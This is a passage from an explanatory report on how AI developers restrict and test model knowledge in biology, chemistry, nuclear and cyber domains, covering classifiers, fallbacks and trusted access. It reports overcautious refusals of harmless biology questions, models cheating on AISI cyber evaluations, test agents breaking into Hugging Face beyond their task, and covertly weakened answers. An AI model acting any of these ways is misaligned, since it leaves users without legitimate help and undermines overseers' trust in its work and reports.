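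OpenAI drew similar complaints in September 2025, when it began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. ChatGPT identified the model in use only if the user asked. Although the switch was silent, OpenAI intended it to produce more careful answers, not to weaken them. Goldman mentions another Anthropic dispute, over quiet changes to Claude Code earlier in 2026 that developers said had degraded the tool. Such complaints don't establish a covert restriction, because a company can also make a product worse by accident or to save money.

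### The biology restriction after launch

The day after the release, The News International was already treating the refusals as fact in its headline, *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash over rerouted biology and chemistry questions, even though Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery. News reports can't show how often this happened, but Anthropic later confirmed the critics' main point. In June it had written that "most" biology requests would go to Opus, and in August it wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with "almost all" of them blocked.

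Anthropic explains that a broad classifier was quicker to build than a precise one. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Other users therefore got access earlier, while biologists faced broader restrictions but could still use the Opus models they already had.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Anthropic staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

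| Date in 2026 | What happened to biology requests |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched, with Opus 4.8 answering almost all of them |
| 7 August | New classifier allowed most everyday health and educational questions; Opus 5 answered the blocked ones |
| September | Fable 5.1 launched, still sending life-science research and development to Opus |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launched with about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, but most biology research still blocked |

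Anthropic has described the effect of the August change in two ways with different meanings. In August, it reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* instead said that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old classifier had triggered fallbacks on 1,000 biology requests, 700 of them elementary or medical and 300 about research. By the August description, about 150 fallbacks would remain. By the September description, 105 would remain for elementary or medical requests and as many as 300 for research, so the total might have fallen by only about 60%.

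Both descriptions are consistent with a large improvement for patients, students and doctors. Someone who asks Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result or explain a symptom should now usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself. A virologist might notice little change, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic wrote in August that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

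If the August figure covers all biology requests, and the November reduction was a further cut from that level, about 9 blocks would remain for every 100 at launch. However, the number of blocks also depends on what people ask. Biologists who stopped using Fable 5 in June no longer trigger its classifier, so blocks in ordinary use could fall even if the classifier treated research the same as before. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still passes most biology research tasks to Opus 5.

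A change can also take effect on different dates depending on how someone reaches the model. According to an Anthropic help page, the company added the new classifier to its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. In the meantime, two people could have sent the same question to "Fable 5" and received answers from different models.

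Anthropic charges for requests about biology, distillation and AI development even when its classifier blocks them before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and the company says its false positive rates are lowest in these three categories. A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake still pays for it, and also pays for the Opus answer if automatic switching is on.

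Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely and later redeployed them. Anthropic's notices mention export controls on Mythos 5 and the US government's approval of renewed access for some American organisations. Unlike the classifiers, this interruption affected every subject, and no user could mistake it for a gap in the models' knowledge.

### A refused question about patient samples

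Systems other than Fable also have restrictions on biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede, 2026) describes a comparison by Bede and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. Quick wrote a request for a short research report on a soap-like plant compound that breaks open human cells in patient samples, and he graded the replies. The compound is used to remove human DNA, which makes it easier to find the DNA of microbes that may be causing an infection.

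Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered and scored 75%. Four *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, also answered. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 85% at their highest reasoning settings, and the open-weight models' other replies scored between 60% and 75%. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents and took three and a half minutes.

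The comparison used only one request, and Quick apparently gave each answer a single grade. DeepSeek scored 60% at its lower reasoning setting and 85% at its higher one, a gap as large as any between the models that answered, so the comparison can't establish which model knows most about the subject. It is better evidence about the refusal. Opus 5.5 almost certainly had the knowledge to answer, since Quick judged all the other models factually accurate and the older Claude had answered the same question.

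Bede adds that Claude's filters were erratic even within a single release. In one week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and a basic term in sequence analysis, but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. These reports are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the jump in Opus 5.5's score that SecureBio later traced to the model's outer filter.

The refusal also did not prevent any uplift, since anyone could get the information from an open-weight model for a few cents. Fable 5's best molecular design work may be harder to find elsewhere.

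### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic's main way of accommodating professional biologists is its Life Sciences Verification Programme. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, it had introduced a more limited version, which gives vetted users Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps all the model's other safeguards in place. Users in the programme can therefore still have biology requests refused, though much less often if the safeguards work as intended.

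Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. In September, access to Mythos 5.1 was open only to American organisations, and by November Anthropic had expanded the programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial applications in biomedical research to apply for the current Mythos. The programme also covers the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, which matters to researchers like Quick whose requests those models block.

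Approved users give up some privacy in return for access. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It is introducing a system that would instead hold the data on the customer's infrastructure. Until that is ready, some customers in its cybersecurity programme can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing. The life-science programme has no such exception, so a laboratory with unpublished drug candidates might reasonably hesitate to join.

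According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can qualify for a cheaper plan, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. These offers lower the price of using Claude and are separate from the verification programme, which changes which questions Claude will answer.

OpenAI relies more on safe but partial answers and on checks of the user's account, and reserves GPT-Rosalind-6 for approved organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another way for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company to use a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for legitimate researchers.

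Each approach has a drawback for biologists without special access. Fable 5's fallback gives them a full answer, but from a weaker model, which Anthropic's apps identify. A partial answer from one of OpenAI's models may contain better science, but the user may not realise that something is missing. For example, when an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a hazardous material with a harmless one, a user could have thought the reply answered the original question unless the model mentioned the change.

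### Five suspected misuse cases

Under trusted access, a developer focuses less on the question and more on who is asking it. Anthropic offered evidence for this shift on 10 September 2026 in a threat assessment covering December to August. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

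In two of the cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities to understand it and its potential to cause a pandemic. Governments and universities have funded such research for legitimate purposes, so a request for help doesn't reveal what the person intends. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide it.

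Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern are connected with significant dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls". It did not present the cases as proof that Claude was about to enable an attack. In its view, developers will need information about accounts and institutions to verify users, and will have to retain some data to detect misuse.

The disclosure "met some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters report. Five suspected cases in nine months are weak evidence of how common misuse is, since Anthropic may have missed others or misread these. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, which supports its restrictions and data collection. Even so, the cases are good evidence for the narrower claim that intent is hard to judge. Anthropic could study these accounts at length and still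 described the misuse only as potential, and a classifier has much less information to work with.

The cases are also a reason not to rely too heavily on verification. People who routinely evade access controls may be able to pass an institutional check, perhaps by working for a real laboratory. Confirming that someone is a virologist also doesn't show a developer what that person will do.

### The developers' rules on open refusal

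Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on hidden restrictions. Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may decline a request without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining and should not provide a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI instructed its models not to mislead users by making false statements or withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

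Under such rules, a model can refuse to explain how a toxin works, and even refuse to discuss why. It can also give general safety information and say that it has left out the details. It would break the rules if it omitted the important step and presented its reply as complete.

These rules govern the model's own conduct, but Anthropic applied its covert measure from outside the model. A model whose internal states engineers have altered might try its hardest and still give a poor answer. Anthropic could therefore claim that Claude had not been dishonest, even though the user received the kind of answer that Claude should not give under the constitution. Anthropic has not made this argument publicly, and its apology suggests that it saw little value in doing so.

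Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5 about the measures after giving it internal documentation. Its answers included several concerns and a preference for the visible fallback over the original version. These answers are weak support for openness, because Anthropic trains the model towards the values in its constitution and would expect such answers.

Laws on AI transparency mostly do not cover undisclosed restrictions. Under the EU's AI Act, Anthropic has to put an invisible watermark in text from models released after 2 August 2026 and provide a way to detect it. The watermark can show that Claude probably wrote an answer, but not whether Claude's abilities were reduced when it did.

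General consumer law may be more relevant. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A paying customer could argue that secretly weakened answers meet this test. A company could reply that it had disclosed the policy in a system card, and a court would have to decide whether one paragraph in a 319-page document was enough.

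### The argument over disclosure

The case for secrecy is that a visible block gives an attacker information. Suppose each reworded request has a 2% chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker who sees every block can keep trying, and has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If every attempt produced a plausible answer, the attacker would also have to work out which answers were sound, which in biology could take weeks of laboratory work for each one. Anthropic's charge for blocked requests is a milder response to the same problem, since it makes repeated attempts more expensive without deceiving anyone.

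A hidden restriction works less well when users can easily test the model's answers. An AI company that suspected Fable 5 of writing poor training code could run the code, compare it with code from Opus 4.8, and probably find the difference within a day. Covert weakening would be much harder to detect in biology, for legitimate scientists as well as for attackers. Experienced researchers would catch more errors than the novices in the laboratory trial did, but they might still waste time and materials on deliberately weakened advice. In medicine, a wrong answer could harm a patient.

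Users also can't report a mistake that they can't see. Anthropic relies partly on complaints about blocked requests to make its classifiers more precise. A biologist who receives a poor answer instead of a notice will probably blame the model rather than complain that the question was harmless. Covert false positives would therefore tend to persist, and independent testers would record them as knowledge gaps.

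Most of the people affected by an unannounced restriction could easily be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The service would weaken its answers to 95 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the misleading answers would go to people who had done nothing wrong. With a visible fallback, those people would at least know to check the answer or ask elsewhere.

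The argument for secrecy would be far stronger with a much more precise classifier. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 100,000, almost everyone who received a misleading answer would be dangerous. Fable 5's biology classifier has a deliberate safety margin and isn't meant to be that precise.

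## Chemistry, nuclear and cyber questions

A tester usually needs an expert's judgement or weeks of laboratory work to check whether a model's answer in biology is right. In computer security, testers can often check an answer much sooner by running it, so they can measure ability more directly. Chemistry is somewhere in between. In nuclear weapons design, the people who could check an answer are bound by secrecy rules.

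### Checking a cyber answer by running it

If a model claims to have found a flaw in a program, a tester can check by trying to exploit it on an isolated computer, even if nobody knew about the flaw beforehand. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, uses this method in its FrontierCyber tests, where models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

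A working attack can confirm a model's claim that a program has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks can fully confirm a claim that the program is safe, because there may be a flaw somewhere nobody tried.

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that experts build to test a whole attack rather than a single flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take protected data from an internal database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026),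 the scoring groups the steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still shows how far the model got.

A plausible but wrong answer earns no credit on a cyber range, because the model can't continue until the step works. The model also has to notice and correct its own mistakes. A range measures what the model can do by itself, whereas the results of the laboratory trial with novices also depended on how people used the model's advice.

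Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that no earlier model had.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the latest figures for The Last Ones. CAISI is the American government's counterpart to AISI. By the summer, the two most successful models had finished 7 and 6 of their 10 attempts, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once and reached step 17 on average. Ten attempts are too few to tell which of the top two models is better, since a model that finishes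 7 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Their lead over Kimi K3 is harder to attribute to luck, because the average number of steps also shows a gap.

Failure on a range is harder to interpret than success. As AISI points out, a model that stalls may lack the security skill for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. It may also have run out of tokens. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. Anyone who saw only the first result might have reported a gap in the model's knowledge.

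A model's success on a cyber test can also mislead. The Last Ones contains a route that its builders put there, has no defenders, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders for this reason. Models also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A check that only confirms the model reached the goal could credit it for an unintended shortcut, so testers also need to read the record of what it did.

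AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Without a planted route, the models must have found their own, which is stronger evidence of ability than solving The Last Ones.

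A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result is weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. The range also had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some standard Windows defences for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

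AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a larger budget or a human partner could get more out of the models than AISI did, while a real network with alert defenders could stop an attack that worked in the simulation.

### The tested model and the public one

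AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't show what a customer would get. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use requests that OpenAI wants the model to refuse, so they don't measure how often it turns away a network administrator with an ordinary question.

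GPT-6.2 Astra is a stronger model than GPT-6 Astra, but tighter default restrictions made it less useful for permitted security work. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a working attack in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A security professional comparing the two public products could easily conclude that the older one knew more.

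Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic does not claim its lowest false positive rates for cybersecurity, so a harmless security question is probably more likely than a harmless biology question to trigger the filter.

As with protein design, Anthropic's published cyber scores for its 5.2 models come from Mythos, not the public Fable. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is listed in the same row at 61%, but the scores can't be used to rank the two models because, according to a footnote, they come from different tasks.

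Security teams can apply for access to the restricted abilities through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program covers Mythos 5.2 and the less capable Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so approval can change what a team gets from a model it already uses. Anthropic also extended a related scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, specifically for authorised research on software flaws. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the targets that a researcher has permission to examine. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. The main risk in biology access programmes is what the user will do with an answer, but in a cyber programme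 the model's own actions are also a risk.

For open-weight models, the public version differs little from the tested one. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its restrictions. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that interval holds, restricting a closed model delays access to an ability by months.

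### Chemistry has fewer tests

A chemist can look up a boiling point, calculate whether an equation balances, or use software to check that a name matches a molecule's structure. Checking a prediction about an untried reaction takes an experiment. Many university laboratories could run one with ordinary substances, but few may lawfully make a chemical weapons agent to check a model's answer. Public tests therefore mostly measure general chemistry, and a reader has to guess how well the results apply to dangerous substances.

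The best-known of these tests is ChemBench (Mirza et al., 2025), which has more than 2,600 questions, most of them multiple choice. The best models outscored the best human chemists in the study on average, but they failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. On some questions about chemical safety, a model's stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether its answer was right. This is dangerous for ordinary users, because someone who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix may have only the model's tone to judge the answer by.

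*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a competing test, argues that a model can often answer ChemBench questions by eliminating implausible options, without reasoning about the chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test largely avoids this weakness. The paper notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61% on ChemBench and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 64%. It seems more likely that ChemBench mostly rewards recall than that reasoning helps so little in chemistry.

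Those models are now old, and the newer evidence is thinner than in biology. *ChemPro* (2026), which tested 45 models on questions of increasing difficulty, notes that test makers have given chemistry comparatively little attention. *ChemInsight* (November 2026) reports consistently low scores for understanding and reasoning, even though eight of the models it tested were recent reasoning models. It also states that models still do worse than human experts in chemistry, which seems to contradict ChemBench.

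ChemBench and *ChemInsight* may measure different things. ChemBench covers all of chemistry, which favours a model that has read about the whole field over a specialised chemist. A harder test of reasoning would remove much of that advantage. However, *ChemInsight* cites publications from 2025 to support its statement about human experts, so it is weak evidence about how the best models of late 2026 compare with chemists.

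Developers' safety reports also seem to cover chemistry less than biology, although they often give both subjects a single risk level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card has a chapter called "Biological and Chemical Capabilities". The headings for the tests behind its High and Critical levels mention only biological capabilities. The chapter's additional assessments may include some chemistry, but GPT-6.2 Astra's "High in biology and chemistry" label does not necessarily mean that both subjects were tested equally extensively.

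Anthropic's reports show a similar imbalance. The Claude Opus 5 system card lists two automated tests for novel weapons, both biological, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons for Mythos 5.1. Separating rare earths from one another is a chemistry problem, so the Mythos 5.2 exercise on them was an improvement if Anthropic meant it as the chemical counterpart to the bacteriophage exercise.

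Developers may have good reason to concentrate on biology, since chemical agents don't spread the way viruses do. But this focus makes a refusal in chemistry harder to interpret. RefusalBench, BioSecBench-Refusal and BioTIER all concern biology, so a chemist has much less to consult.

### Nuclear questions and secret answers

Anyone with the right textbooks can check an answer about how a reactor works, but the details that matter most for building a nuclear weapon are classified, so outsiders can't write a good test of them or mark the answers. A government expert could do both, but publishing the answer key would release the secrets. Even telling a developer which of its model's answers were correct could confirm secret information to people without clearance.

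Models learn mainly from public text, so they probably lack many of these details. They could still repeat a leak, combine published facts into something sensitive, or produce a convincing design that would never work. An outside physicist may not be able to tell which has happened.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents.

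Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, partly because it could not share users' real conversations with the government. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the tests used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic announced the result in August 2025, when the classifier was already monitoring part of Claude's traffic.

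In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. From these figures we can work out how the test was composed. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must equal 5.2% of the concerning share:

concerning share = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost all ordinary conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags none of those 80 could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts in general. The classifier may also do worse on real conversations, because Anthropic refined it using feedback on artificial ones.

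The classifier did produce some false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless using a second system, which summarises flagged conversations together to give more context. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These catches are better evidence than the artificial test, although Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts the classifier missed.

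None of these figures measures Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The classifier sorts conversations by whether they look dangerous, and it could catch 94.8% of concerning prompts even if the model receiving them had no knowledge of nuclear physics. A flagged conversation might contain a correct design detail, a mistake or a refusal. The NNSA may have gained a good idea of Claude's knowledge from its year of testing, but Anthropic's account includes no results.

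Users may also have trouble recognising a nuclear restriction. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that developers can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb, so models will probably restrict their answers to some harmless questions. But Anthropic doesn't list nuclear weapons among the subjects that cause a visible switch from Fable 5 or 5.1 to another model. A student who gets a vague answer about uranium enrichment, with no notice of a switch, therefore can't conclude that the model has told them all it knows.

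### The four domains compared

Biology has had the most extensive outside testing of the three domains where an answer can't be verified by running it on a computer. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without the outer biology filters or the model's own biology refusals. The table lists the main ways to check an answer in each domain, and its last column draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current practice.

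| Domain | How someone can check an answer | Who can check it | How a restriction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Compare it with an answer key agreed by experts, or run an experiment that may take weeks | Specialists and equipped laboratories; chosen testers can also compare versions with and without safeguards | A refusal, a partial answer, or a visible switch from Fable to an Opus model |
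| Chemistry | Use reference data, calculation or software, or run an experiment | Most trained chemists for ordinary substances; few authorised laboratories for weapons agents | Much as in biology, but with fewer published refusal rates to compare it with |
| Nuclear weapons | Compare it with classified knowledge; textbooks cover only the open science | Government experts with clearance, who usually can't publish their marks | Probably a refusal or a vague answer; a monitoring flag may be invisible to the user |
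| Cybersecurity | Run it on an isolated system and read the record of what the model did | Anyone with the skill and a copy of the software; AISI and other chosen testers for versions without safeguards | A refusal, or a visible switch from Fable to an Opus model; a weakened answer may fail when someone runs it |
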